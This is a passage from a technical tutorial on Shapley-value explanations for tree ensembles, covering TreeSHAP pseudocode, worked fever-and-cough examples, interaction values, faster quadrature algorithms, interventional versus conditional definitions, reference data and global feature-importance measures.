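RECURSE(root, [], [], 1, 1, none)

RECURSE(node, path, w, z, o, feature):
    path, w = EXTEND(path, w, z, o, feature)
    if node is a leaf:
        for k = 1 to length(path) - 1:
            total = sum of the weights left by UNWIND(path, w, k)
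            contribution[path[k].feature] +=
                total * (path[k].o - path[k].z) * node.value
    else:
        hot  = the child that x goes to
        cold = the other child
        z0, o0 = 1, 1
        if path has an entry k for node.feature:
            z0, o0 = path[k].z, path[k].o
            path, w = UNWIND(path, w, k)
        RECURSE(hot,  path, w, z0 * hot.cover  / node.cover, o0, node.feature)
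        RECURSE(cold, path, w, z0 * cold.cover / node.cover, 0,  node.feature)

EXTEND(path, w, z, o, feature):
    l = length(path)
    append (feature, z, o) to path
    append 1 to w if l = 0, otherwise append 0
    for i = l - 1 down to 0:
        w[i+1] = w[i+1] + o * w[i] * (i + 1) / (l + 1)
        w[i]   = z * w[i] * (l - i) / (l + 1)
    return path, w

UNWIND(path, w, k):
    l = length(path) - 1
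    z, o = path[k].z, path[k].o
    n = w[l]
    for i = l - 1 down to 0:
        if o is not 0:
            t = w[i]
            w[i] = n * (l + 1) / ((i + 1) * o)
            n = t - w[i] * z * (l - i) / (l + 1)
        else:
            w[i] = w[i] * (l + 1) / (z * (l - i))
    remove path[k] and the last weight w[l]
    return path, w
```

The first call puts a dummy entry at the start of the path, so the weights that remain after one UNWIND are exactly those in the Shapley formula. EXTEND divides by l + 1 here because UNWIND reverses it only with that divisor. The listing in the 2019 paper divides by l.

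For the leaf with value 80 in Model A, both features have z = 1/2 and o = 1. Adding Fever changes the weights from [1] to [1/4, 1/2], and adding Cough changes them to [1/12, 1/6, 1/3]. Removing Fever then gives [1/4, 1/2], which sums to 3/4. Fever's contribution is 3/4 × (1 − 1/2) × 80 = 30, and Cough's is the same. The other leaves contribute nothing because their values are zero.

Model B has two leaves that matter:

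| Leaf | Adds to Fever | Adds to Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and Cough, value 90 | 3/4 × (1 − 1/2) × 90 = 33.75 | 3/4 × (1 − 1/2) × 90 = 33.75 |
| Cough without Fever, value 10 | 3/4 × (0 − 1/2) × 10 = −3.75 | 1/4 × (1 − 1/2) × 10 = 1.25 |
| Total | 30 | 35 |

The leaf with value 10 affects the result even though this person never reaches it. Once we know about the fever, we can rule out that leaf, so its value lowers Fever's contribution. In the path method, such leaves affect the result only through the averages at the nodes on the person's path.

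A path in a tree of depth D has at most D different features, so EXTEND and UNWIND each take up to about D steps. A leaf needs one UNWIND for each feature on its path, or about D² steps in all, which outweighs the work at the inner nodes. The total running time is therefore O(TLD²). It no longer depends on the number of features in the dataset, because a leaf involves only the features on its own path. For trees of depth 6 in a model with 20 features, a factor of about a million (2^20) falls to 36 (6²).

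In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues needed 0.08 seconds to explain one prediction from an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features. Methods that treat the model as a black box have to sample feature sets and run the model on each, so their results vary from run to run. For the 333-feature kidney disease data in the 2019 paper, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to reduce this variation to a low level.

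### Separating interactions from main effects

SHAP interaction values split each feature's contribution into a main effect and a share of its interaction with each of the other features. In Model A, they show how much of fever's 30 points depends on the cough, which can't be read from the total alone.

For two features i and j, the interaction given a set S of other known features is

∇_ij(S) = f_x(S ∪ {i, j}) − f_x(S ∪ {i}) − f_x(S ∪ {j}) + f_x(S).

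It measures how much more feature i adds when j is known than when it is not. The interaction value is a weighted average over all sets, halved so that each feature gets an equal share:

Φ_ij = Σ_(S ⊆ N∖{i,j}) [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 2)! / (2·(M − 1)!) ] · ∇_ij(S).

What remains of the feature's Shapley value is its main effect, Φ_ii = φ_i − Σ_(j≠i) Φ_ij.

In Model A, ∇ is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20. Each symptom gets half of this, 10 points, and has a main effect of 30 − 10 = 20. The same calculation for Model B, and for a second person in Model A, gives:

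| | Fever, main | Cough, main | Interaction, Fever's share | Interaction, Cough's share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, both symptoms | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Model B, both symptoms | 20 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 65 |
| Model A, fever but no cough | 20 | −20 | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Model B adds 10 points for a cough. Half of all people have a cough, so this raises the average output by 5 points and this person's output by 10. The 5-point difference appears entirely in Cough's main effect, whereas ordinary Shapley values could not show whether the interaction had changed too.

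In the last row, the model's output is 0, yet Fever's Shapley value is 20 − 10 = +10. Knowing only that the person has a fever raises the expected output, and the missing cough then more than cancels the increase. A positive contribution therefore does not mean that removing the feature would lower this person's prediction.

The interaction value is also half the difference between two Shapley values of feature i, one with j always present and the other with j always absent. TreeSHAP can compute both. Repeating this for every feature j takes O(TMLD²) time, so interaction values take much longer to compute than ordinary contributions when there are many features.

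In the 2018 survival model, Lundberg and colleagues found that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. This interaction with age explained most of the differences in contribution among people with the same blood pressure.

### Evidence from 2018 to 2020

The early evidence for Shapley values came mainly from comparisons with people's intuitions and from tests that hide features. In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues showed Model A to 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants didn't need to know anything about machine learning. The researchers told them that a fever and a cough had raised a person's risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. Most often, people split the points equally. Fewer gave more to Fever, and fewer still gave more to Cough, which is the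 feature the path method favors. But any symmetric rule divides the points equally in Model A, so the study shows only that people preferred symmetry in one small tree, and it provides little evidence about the other properties.

The 2019 paper extended the comparison to 12 scenarios based on simple models. Methods based on Shapley values agreed with the human consensus in all 12, and the path method did not. This is broader support, but the participants were still judging how to divide credit in models small enough for them to work out the answer themselves. Neither study tested whether contributions help someone predict a large model's behaviour or find its mistakes.

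The same paper compared eight explanation methods on 21 metrics, using three types of model for each of three datasets. One dataset was for a classification task about kidney disease, and the other two were for synthetic regression tasks. Three of the metrics were running time, local accuracy and whether the method guarantees consistency. The others measured how hiding features affected the model. One of them, for example, measured how high the output stayed when all features were hidden except those with the most positive contributions. To hide a feature, the paper replaced its value with the feature's mean, a value from a random training example, or an estimate based on correlations with the other features.

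TreeExplainer, the software that contains TreeSHAP, performed best overall on all three datasets. The benchmark's size makes this stronger evidence than the user studies, but some of the advantage is built in, because Shapley values have local accuracy and consistency by definition and the researchers who designed the metrics also developed the method. The hiding tests are more independent, but replacing hidden features with means or random values can create impossible inputs, such as a patient with anaemia and a normal red blood cell level. Estimating the hidden values from correlations avoids this but, as Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge, favours methods that credit correlated features. Value functions are regression models, and the benchmark tested regression only on synthetic data.

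Another test from 2018 grouped people by their feature contributions instead of their feature values. If the contributions describe the model well, people in the same group should have similar predictions. Predictions varied less within groups based on Shapley values than within groups based on path contributions. This was true for income predictions from census data and, by a wider margin, for cognitive scores in Alzheimer's disease.

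### Faster exact algorithms

TreeSHAP remained the standard method for years, but it becomes slow and inaccurate on deep trees. UNWIND subtracts numbers that may be almost equal, and the resulting rounding errors grow with the length of the path. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) avoids both problems by replacing the list of set sizes with an integral.

Suppose each feature joins at a random time between 0 and 1. This produces every order with equal probability. If feature i joins at time p, every other feature has already joined with probability p, independently of the rest. Averaging over p therefore gives the Shapley value. The weights agree because

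∫₀¹ p^s·(1 − p)^(M−s−1) dp = s!·(M − s − 1)! / M!.

In the notation used for TreeSHAP, a leaf's contribution to feature i becomes

v · (o_i − z_i) · ∫₀¹ Π_(j≠i) [ (1 − p)·z_j + p·o_j ] dp,

where the product covers the other features on the path. For the leaf with value 80 in Model A, the integral of (1 − p)/2 + p is 3/4, and the result is again 30.

On a path with d different features, the integrand is a polynomial in p of degree at most d − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature replaces the integral with a weighted sum of the integrand's values at n fixed points, and is exact for polynomials up to degree 2n − 1. Wettenstein and colleagues always use eight points, so the result is exact for up to 16 different features on a path, apart from rounding. For paths with more features, they found that the error was below the precision of the single-precision numbers that XGBoost returns. Their program also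 adds up the leaves below each split before crediting the split's feature, instead of looping over the whole path at every leaf. The work per tree therefore grows with the number of leaves but hardly with depth.

On 12 XGBoost models, the new method was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a CPU, with a median of 3.84. The largest gain was for a model of 1,000 trees of depth up to 52, where explaining 1,000 predictions took 0.78 seconds instead of 8.3. The smallest was for a model of ten shallow trees that predicts house prices, for which TreeSHAP was already fast. On a GPU, the new method was 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as *GPUTreeShap*, the GPU version of TreeSHAP. The gains were larger for interaction values, with a median speed-up of 12.86 on the CPU, but GPUTreeShap was faster in three of the 11 GPU comparisons.

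Mohammadi and colleagues derived the same calculation from a more general starting point. Their method, QuadraSHAP, covers any function that is a sum of products with one factor per feature. A tree has this form because each leaf supplies one product. The user can set an error tolerance, and the program calculates in advance how many points will meet it, ignoring rounding errors. The tolerance is most useful for models whose products involve thousands of features. For trees, the result is exact with half as many points as there are different features on the longest path, rounded up.

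On random forests of very deep trees that classify text, QuadraSHAP was 7 to 30 times as fast as TreeSHAP. The two methods agreed at depth 20, but at depth 100 TreeSHAP's contributions missed the required total by as much as a billion, while QuadraSHAP's error stayed below one part in a trillion. Boosted trees are rarely deep enough for TreeSHAP to fail like this, but checking that the contributions add up is quick and would reveal the error.

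QuadraSHAP's GPU implementation was faster than XGBoost's version of Quadrature-TreeSHAP in 17 of 18 tests. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute this to implementation differences, since both methods evaluate the same integrand. The biggest gains were on single large trees. The exception was a forest of 32 trees explained in batches of 64, which is closer to how people use boosted models.

Most users will get the new algorithm without changing their code. XGBoost has adopted Quadrature-TreeSHAP for its existing options `pred_contribs=True` and `pred_interactions=True`, and the shap package calls XGBoost for path-dependent explanations of XGBoost models. For higher-order interactions, Wettenstein and colleagues define the interaction without halving it, so the pair in Model A gets a single value of 20 instead of two shares of 10.

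The contributions stay the same, except that rounding errors are smaller. For boosted trees, both methods reproduce TreeSHAP's path-dependent averages, which weight the two branches of a split on an absent feature according to how the training examples divided at that split.

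## Decide what it means for a feature to be absent

TreeSHAP calculates f_x(S), the expected output when only the features in S are known, by weighting branches by cover. At least two other definitions of this average are reasonable, and each gives its own unique set of Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) conclude in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the uniqueness theorem is meaningless as an argument for any one of these definitions.

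The choice made no difference in the fever and cough trees because the two symptoms were independent. It matters when features are correlated, as they usually are in real data.

### Three definitions

U denotes the absent features and S the known ones. The known features keep their values from the input x, written x_S, and the definitions differ in how they fill in U.

The path-dependent definition is the cover-weighted recursion from the previous section. It needs only the saved trees and their covers.

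The interventional definition takes the absent values from reference data, whatever the known values are:

f_x(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_U) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σ_k f(x_S, r_U^k),

where r^1 to r^n are the rows of the reference dataset. A program copies each row, overwrites the columns in S with the values from x, runs the model and averages the outputs.

The resulting contributions are also the average of n separate comparisons, each between x and one reference row. For a tree, such a comparison doesn't require listing the feature sets. At each leaf, the program sorts the features on the path into four groups:

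- x satisfies every split on the feature, but the row does not. Let a be the number of these features.
- The row satisfies every split on the feature, but x does not. Let b be their number.
- Both satisfy every split, so the feature makes no difference.
- Neither does, so no mixture of x and the row can reach this leaf, and the program skips it.

A mixture reaches the leaf only if it takes all a features from x and all b from the row. A leaf with value v therefore adds v·(a−1)!·b!/(a+b)! to the contribution of each of the a features, and subtracts v·a!·(b−1)!/(a+b)! from that of each of the b features. Each fraction is the share of orders in which adding that feature lets the mixture reach the leaf or stops it from doing so. The running time is O(TLn), compared with O(TLD²) for TreeSHAP. For trees of depth 6, a reference set of 1,000 rows therefore takes roughly 28 times as long (1,000/36),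 ignoring constant factors.

The conditional definition averages only over inputs that agree with x on the known features:

f_x(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

The simplest procedure is to average the predictions for the training examples that match x on every feature in S. This works for a few yes/no features, but with continuous features, few or no other examples match. If no other example shares any value with x, then knowing any one feature leaves only x itself. The first feature in each order gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same contribution, regardless of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made the contributions of all ten features in a diabetes model equal. Counting nearby values as matches helped, but the contributions then depended on how close the values had to be.

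Other procedures estimate the distribution of the absent features. If all features follow a joint normal distribution with means μ and covariances Σ, the absent features have the expected values

μ_U + Σ_US · Σ_SS⁻¹ · (x_S − μ_S),

and a program can draw samples around them. It can also weight training examples by their distance from x, or train a neural network to generate plausible values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models pretrained on tables. Whatever the estimator, an exact calculation needs an estimate for every set of known features, and 20 features have more than a million sets.

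Conditional contributions also rule out the previous section's shortcut of leaving out features that a tree never tests, because such a feature can carry information about the features the tree does test. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two functions, y² and x, where x and y are correlated. If each function is explained using only its own variable, y gets a contribution of 22.5 from y² and nothing from x, but y gets 13.25 in the sum of the functions. They call this a failure of linearity. If both features are included each time, y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, which add up to 13.25. A program can therefore explain the trees one by one, as long as it includes every feature for every tree.

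### A battery and its charge light

Suppose a robot's battery is charged half of the time, and the robot has a light that is on exactly when the battery is charged. Let x₁ be 1 if the battery is charged and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if the light is on and 0 otherwise. The model is f = 10·x₁, so it doesn't use x₂. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the same example without the factor of 10.

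When both features are 1, the prediction is 10 and the baseline is 5. The averages are:

| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Battery | 10 | 10 |
| Light | 5 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Under the interventional definition, the battery adds 5 in either order and the light adds nothing, so the contributions are 5 and 0. Under the conditional definition, knowing the light's state is equivalent to knowing the battery's. Whichever feature comes first adds 5 and the other adds nothing, so each contributes 2.5 on average.

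Interventional contributions describe how the model's output changes when someone overwrites one input and leaves the others alone. Conditional contributions describe how much someone guessing the output would learn from being told a feature's value. Neither describes the effect of changing the feature in the world. For example, a lamp's brightness may indicate how charged its battery is, but fitting a new bulb would not charge the battery.

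Path-dependent contributions can match either result. A tree with a single split on the battery gives 5 and 0. Another tree with the same outputs might ask about the light first and the battery second. Once the light is known to be on, almost all the training examples at the next node have a charged battery, so the expected output is already close to 10 and the contributions are close to 2.5 each. (A few examples must have a faulty light, or the second split would have nothing to separate.)

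### Two trees that agree on everything except the explanation

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, constructed a case with weaker correlation. Their model has two features, and only whether each is below or above zero matters:

| X₁ | X₂ | Share of inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below | Below | 33% | 2.03 |
| Above | Below | 1% | 2.03 |
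| Below | Above | 27% | 1 |
| Above | Above | 39% | 2 |

One tree splits on X₂ first and the other on X₁ first, but they compute the same function. Their first splits reduce the squared error by almost the same amount, so small differences in the training data could decide which tree the algorithm builds.

Take an input from the third row. Its output of 1 is 0.740 below the average of 1.740. If we treat the features as yes/no, the definitions divide this difference as follows:

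| | Average, X₁ known | Average, X₂ known | Contribution of X₁ | Contribution of X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, X₂ first | 1.350 | 1.591 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, X₁ first | 1.567 | 1.400 | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional, either tree | 1.350 | 1.400 | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional, either tree | 1.567 | 1.591 | −0.382 | −0.358 |

For 27% of all inputs, path-dependent TreeSHAP makes X₁ the larger contributor in one tree and X₂ the larger contributor in the other. More training data would not remove this disagreement, because the covers would settle at the same percentages.

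The averages in the table show why this happens. If the feature at the root is known, the recursion follows one branch, and all the covers below come from training examples that match the input on that feature, so the result is the conditional average. If only the lower feature is known, the weights at the root still come from all the training examples, so the result is the interventional average. Each tree therefore mixes the two definitions according to the order of its splits.

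Interventional contributions avoid the problem because they depend only on the model's outputs for mixed inputs, and both trees give the same outputs. This property is called implementation invariance. Conditional contributions also have it if both calculations use the same estimate of the data distribution.

*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) contains another pair of equivalent trees, where one feature's path-dependent contribution is positive in one tree and negative in the other. Both examples use single trees designed to show the problem, so we can't tell from them how often it changes a ranking in a boosted model with hundreds of trees.

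Path-dependent contributions are still the most widely used kind, which Wettenstein and colleagues attribute to their speed. They also need no reference data. The name can mislead, because Lundberg and colleagues presented the tree traversal as a way to compute conditional expectations and made it TreeExplainer's default in 2019. According to Filom and colleagues, the shap package now defaults to interventional contributions, whereas XGBoost's built-in contributions are path-dependent. Two people can therefore explain the same model with standard software and get different numbers.

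### Faithful to the model or to the data

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages. Because these are hard to compute, they approximated them with interventional averages, which are equal to the conditional ones if the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional averages were the right definition from the start. They distinguish a property of the world, such as the battery's charge, from the number that a program receives as input. The inputs cause the program's output, regardless of how the properties they represent affect each other. In Judea Pearl's causal calculus, setting some inputs to fixed values leaves the others with their usual joint distribution, so the expected output is the interventional average. Computing it requires no knowledge of how battery and light affect each other.

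They also compared the two definitions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone motion data. They defined the correct answer as a feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean, and the interventional contributions were closer to it. But this is the formula for interventional contributions in a linear model, so the experiments were almost certain to favor that definition and are weaker support for it than the causal argument.

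The main objection to conditional contributions is that they credit features the model never uses, like the charge light. In Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes study, a linear model used only three of the ten features, yet the other seven all received credit. Someone checking whether a model ignores a protected attribute could wrongly conclude that the model uses it. The missingness property does not prevent this, because it covers only features that never change the averages f_x(S), and knowing that the light is on does change them.

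Defenders reply that such credit can be useful. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a mortality model without body mass index, but conditional contributions still credited body mass index because it was correlated with features in the model. This can reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its developers left out, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis can do so too. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019) interpret symmetry as equal credit for features that are equally informative about the prediction, as the battery and its light are. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) changes the rule for unused features so that a feature must get zero credit only if it affects neither the model nor the distribution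 of the data.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that conditional contributions also depend on which features are on the list. Their argument applies to the earlier tree, where Fever and Cough each contribute 30 points. If the dataset records Cough twice and the tree uses only one copy, no prediction changes, but Fever's conditional contribution rises to 20/3 + 2·40/3 = 33.3. Each copy of Cough gets 20/3 + 40/6 = 13.3, or 26.7 together. Interventional contributions stay at 30 for Fever and 30 for the Cough copy the tree uses, with zero for the unused copy.

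Frye and colleagues address redundant features by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Since the battery controls the light, the battery would always come first and get all 5 points. Kumar and colleagues object that the result then depends on how much the user knows about causes. If the light controlled the battery, the light would get all 5 points from a model that never uses it.

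Interventional contributions have a different weakness, which is that they depend on the model's outputs for impossible inputs. To explain the robot's prediction, the program runs the model on a charged battery with the light off. Suppose training had produced f = 30·x₁ − 20·x₂ instead of 10·x₁. The two models agree on every state that can occur, but the interventional contributions change from 5 and 0 to 15 and −10. Conditional contributions stay at 2.5 each. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar case in which one feature is the product of two others, so almost every mixed input breaks that rule. They also cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on mixed ones, so the explanations make the models look fair.

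Those who side with Janzing and colleagues reply that the explanation concerns the program, and 30·x₁ − 20·x₂ is a different program. This is convincing for someone who is debugging the model or wants to know what it would do with a broken light, but less so for someone who only wants to understand predictions for normal states, since the data did not favor either formula. A tree model cannot produce values as extreme as a linear model can, because every input ends at an existing leaf, but the leaf an impossible input reaches may be an accident of training.

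Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose and illustrate this with two experiments. In one, a model predicted whether loan applicants would default. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by contribution and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This supports using interventional contributions to explain decisions, but the test's design favours them, because changing one input while leaving the others alone is itself an intervention.

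In the other experiment, the researchers looked for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They used gene measurements from leukaemia patients but simulated the response from 40 of the 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered. They used Lasso, a linear method that tends to select one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional contributions identified more of the 40 genes than interventional ones because they also gave credit to genes that Lasso had dropped.

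Replacing Lasso with Elastic Net, a linear method that spreads weight over correlated features, similarly helped interventional contributions identify more of the genes. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Both experiments used linear models, so they provide little evidence about how large these effects are in boosted trees.

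Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 and doubt that Shapley values suit most explanatory purposes. Their objections are sound, but apply to some uses more than others. Explaining why a model made a prediction requires contributions that are zero for unused inputs. Only the interventional definition guarantees this and also gives equivalent models the same explanation. However, its contributions may depend partly on inputs that never occur.

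### Choosing a definition

| Purpose | Definition | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which inputs the model's output depends on | Interventional | Reference rows, and time in proportion to their number |
| Find out which features are informative about the output, whether or not the model uses them | Conditional | A good estimate of how the features depend on each other |
| Explain a very large number of predictions when features are only weakly correlated | Path-dependent | The trees and their covers |

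If the path-dependent definition is attractive for its speed but some features are strongly correlated, it is worth also computing interventional contributions for a few hundred inputs. If the feature rankings differ, the path-dependent contributions partly reflect the order of the splits.

Merging two features that are near-copies often removes the problem. Treated as one feature, the battery and its light get 5 points under both the interventional and the conditional definition. Filom and colleagues also discuss versions of the Shapley value that keep the features separate but account for such groups. One can also drop one copy before training, or replace correlated features with more independent ones, such as a total and a difference.

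### Choosing reference data

The usual choice is a random sample of the inputs the model normally handles. For a value function, it also matters which of the agent's states the sample includes, as a later section explains.

A single reference row can suit a more specific question. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a rejected loan applicant might want to hear only about things they can change. Age isn't one of them, and a reference row with the applicant's age gives it a contribution of zero. When no single row is an obvious choice, they recommend averaging over many rows.

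Contributions also depend on how unusual a value is in the reference data. Suppose a model adds two independent features that can each be 1 or 2, and both are 2 in the input. If the first feature is 2 in 90% of reference rows and the second is 2 in 10%, their contributions are 0.1 and 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a violation of symmetry, since the model treats both features alike. Janzing and colleagues reply that the rarer value explains more of the difference from the average. That seems right for an explanation relative to an average, but it means that contributions don't measure the model's sensitivity to each feature.

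The program should sample whole rows instead of drawing each column separately. Suppose two 0/1 features are always equal, each is 1 half the time, and the model multiplies them. Sampling whole rows then gives a baseline of 0.5. Drawing the columns separately gives 0.25, because it includes combinations that don't occur in the data.

Filom and colleagues report that the shap documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 reference rows and that the experiments by Lundberg and colleagues used 200. The variance of the sampling error is inversely proportional to the number of rows, so halving the typical error takes four times as many rows. In the robot example, the battery's contribution is 10 times the share of reference rows with an empty battery. Its true value is 5, and its standard error is 0.5 with 100 random rows and 0.16 with 1,000. Repeating the calculation with a second random sample reveals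 the error, but checking local accuracy doesn't, because the baseline shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Rare conditions may need more rows. If one state in a hundred has a fault light on, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including no such state. Explanations of normal states would then miss every interaction with the fault.

CatBoost, another boosting library, makes large reference sets practical. All nodes at the same depth of a CatBoost tree use the same split, so the leaf covers are enough to compute the interventional averages. Filom and colleagues use this to compute contributions with the whole training set as reference data. For a regression model with 300 trees and 81 features, their method took about six seconds to prepare lookup tables and then 0.03 seconds to explain 100 predictions. XGBoost trees usually lack this symmetry, so their leaf covers are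 not enough and the program has to go through the reference rows.

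## Summarise contributions over many inputs

With 20 features and 10,000 inputs, a local method returns 200,000 contributions. A global explanation condenses them into one number per feature or into a plot.

### Why signed contributions cancel

Simply averaging the contributions doesn't work. Here are the Shapley values in Model B for the four possible people, who are equally common:

| Person | Output | Fever | Cough |
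|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | 90 | +30 | +35 |
| Fever only | 0 | +10 | −35 |
| Cough only | 10 | −30 | +15 |
| Neither | 0 | −10 | −15 |
| Average | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Average size | | 20 | 25 |

The contributions for one input add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction, so their total averages to zero over the data that defines the baseline. In the path method with cover-weighted node values, the contributions cancel at every split, because n_left·(v_left − v) + n_right·(v_right − v) = 0. For Shapley values, each feature's average contribution is exactly zero if the features are independent. If they are correlated, a single feature's average can differ from zero, but the averages of all features still add up to zero.

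The usual solution is to drop the signs first. The mean absolute SHAP value of feature j over N inputs is

I_j = (1/N) · Σ_i |φ_j(x_i)|,

which is 20 for Fever and 25 for Cough in Model B.

### Five measures of importance

| Measure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Split count | Number of splits on the feature in all trees | How often do the trees test this feature? |
| Gain | Total reduction in training error from those splits | How much did the feature help to fit the training data? |
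| Permutation importance | Rise in error after shuffling the feature's values among the test examples | How much does accuracy depend on the feature? |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | Average size of the feature's contributions | How far does the feature typically move a prediction? |
| Shapley share of R² | Shapley value of the feature for the model's R² | How much of the explained variance comes from the feature? |

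Gonçalves and de Carvalho reviewed 39 applied studies of boosted trees, 32 of which used SHAP. They criticise split count because a feature can appear in many splits that hardly change the output. They also mention a study of football injuries that reported split counts, apparently because this was its software's default.

The two example trees show how much the choice matters. Lundberg and colleagues assume that every person's true risk equals the model's output, so the models make no errors. In Model A, predicting 20 for everyone gives a mean squared error of 1,200. The Fever split lowers it to 800 and the Cough split lowers it to 0, so the gains are 400 and 800. In Model B, the error starts at 1,425. The Cough split comes first and lowers it to 800, and the Fever split then lowers it to 0.

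| | Model A: Fever | Model A: Cough | Model B: Fever | Model B: Cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Permutation importance | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Shapley share of R² | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Model B relies on Cough more than Model A does, but Cough's split count and gain are both lower in Model B. These two measures also misrank Cough in Model B, whereas the other three rank it correctly.

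Like the path method, gain fails because it depends on the order of the splits. If Model B's tree split on Fever first, the gains would be 400 for Fever and 1,025 for Cough. The Shapley share of R² averages over both orders, which gives Cough (625 + 1,025)/2 = 825 of the 1,425 points, or 0.58.

Some programs report the average gain per split instead of the total. In Model B, the averages are 400 for Fever and 625 for Cough. This ranking is right, but only because one of the two Fever splits has zero gain, which halves Fever's average.

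### Moving predictions or improving them

The mean absolute SHAP value measures how much a feature moves the predictions, whether or not this makes them more accurate. Its calculation doesn't use the targets. Permutation importance and the share of R² measure how much a feature contributes to accuracy. *Controlled Experiments on Dark-Matter Halo Structure and Galaxy Morphology I*, a 2026 astronomy paper, treats permutation importance and mean absolute SHAP values as different notions of importance and reports them side by side, both calculated on held-out data.

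In the earlier Titanic model, the passenger ID had a substantial mean absolute SHAP value but negligible permutation importance, which Loecher calculated on examples left out of each tree's training. A large gap of this kind is a useful warning of overfitting.

When a model splits a prediction between two correlated features, their total permutation importance can fall even though their total mean absolute contribution stays the same. In the example of the battery and its charge light, suppose one model outputs 10 points for a charged battery and another outputs 5 for the battery and 5 for the light. With interventional contributions, the mean absolute values for the battery and light are 5 and 0 in the first model and 2.5 each in the second, so the total is 5 in both. The permutation importance of the battery falls from 50 to 12.5, because halving the change in the prediction reduces squared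 error by three quarters. The light also gets 12.5, so the total is only 25. Shuffling one of two correlated features also creates impossible inputs, as interventional averages do.

Shapley values can also divide a model's error, instead of its output, among the features for each prediction. Lundberg and colleagues did this for a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. They trained it on one year of data and applied it to the next three. Partway through the later data, they deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the part of the error due to the feature for one of those rooms changed abruptly. Plots of the error due to individual features also revealed a temporary fault in the hospital's records that nobody had noticed.

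### Why gain favours noisy features

A yes/no feature has one possible threshold, while a feature with 50 different values has 49. Since the training algorithm keeps the best split it finds, more thresholds mean more chances of a large apparent improvement, as *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (2026) explains.

Suppose a split on pure noise has a 5% chance of looking useful. With 49 independent attempts, the chance that at least one looks useful is 1 − 0.95^49, or 92%. The real increase is smaller because neighbouring thresholds divide the examples in nearly the same way, so the attempts are not independent. Gain measures the improvement on the same examples that made the split look good. These chance improvements are all positive, so they add up over hundreds of trees instead of cancelling.

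One remedy is to change how the trees are grown. The conditional inference trees in that paper are grown by first choosing a feature with a statistical test and then searching for a threshold. Another remedy is to leave the model as it is and measure importance on new data.

### How TreeInner corrects gain

Sun found a formula that connects gain with local contributions. For squared error, the total gain of feature k is

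gain_k = (1/ε) · Σ_m Σ_i φ_k,m(x_i) · [y_i − F_(m−1)(x_i)],

where φ_k,m(x_i) is the feature's contribution in tree m according to PreDecomp, the path method adjusted for the L2 penalty. The bracket is the residual that tree m was trained to predict. A feature has a high gain if its contributions tend to have the same sign as the residuals.

This holds for Model A. Fever's path contribution is +20 for the two people with a fever and −20 for the two without. The residual from the average of 20 is +60 for the person with both symptoms and −20 for everyone else. The average product of contribution and residual is (1,200 − 400 + 400 + 400)/4 = 400, which is Fever's gain per person.

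TreeInner uses the same formula with validation data, which was not used to build the trees. If a split only fits noise, its contributions have no systematic relation to the new targets, so the improvements due to chance disappear. TreeInner also works with other local contributions, such as Shapley values.

Noise features often get negative scores. A possible reason, based on the formula, is that when several trees repeat the same spurious split, the earlier ones push the validation predictions in the wrong direction and the later ones push them further. Sun considers the negative scores an advantage because they separate noise from useful features more clearly.

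Sun tested this on two kinds of data in which the relevant features were known. The simulated data had 50 features. Feature j had j + 1 possible values, and the five relevant features were always among the first ten. The other data came from measurements of 80 molecules along the fruit fly genome. Sun again chose five relevant features, shuffled the rest, and generated the targets. In the regression tasks, the noise had 100 times the variance of the signal.

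The scores below are AUCs, each averaged over 20 runs with standard settings. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature gets a higher importance than a randomly chosen noise feature, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

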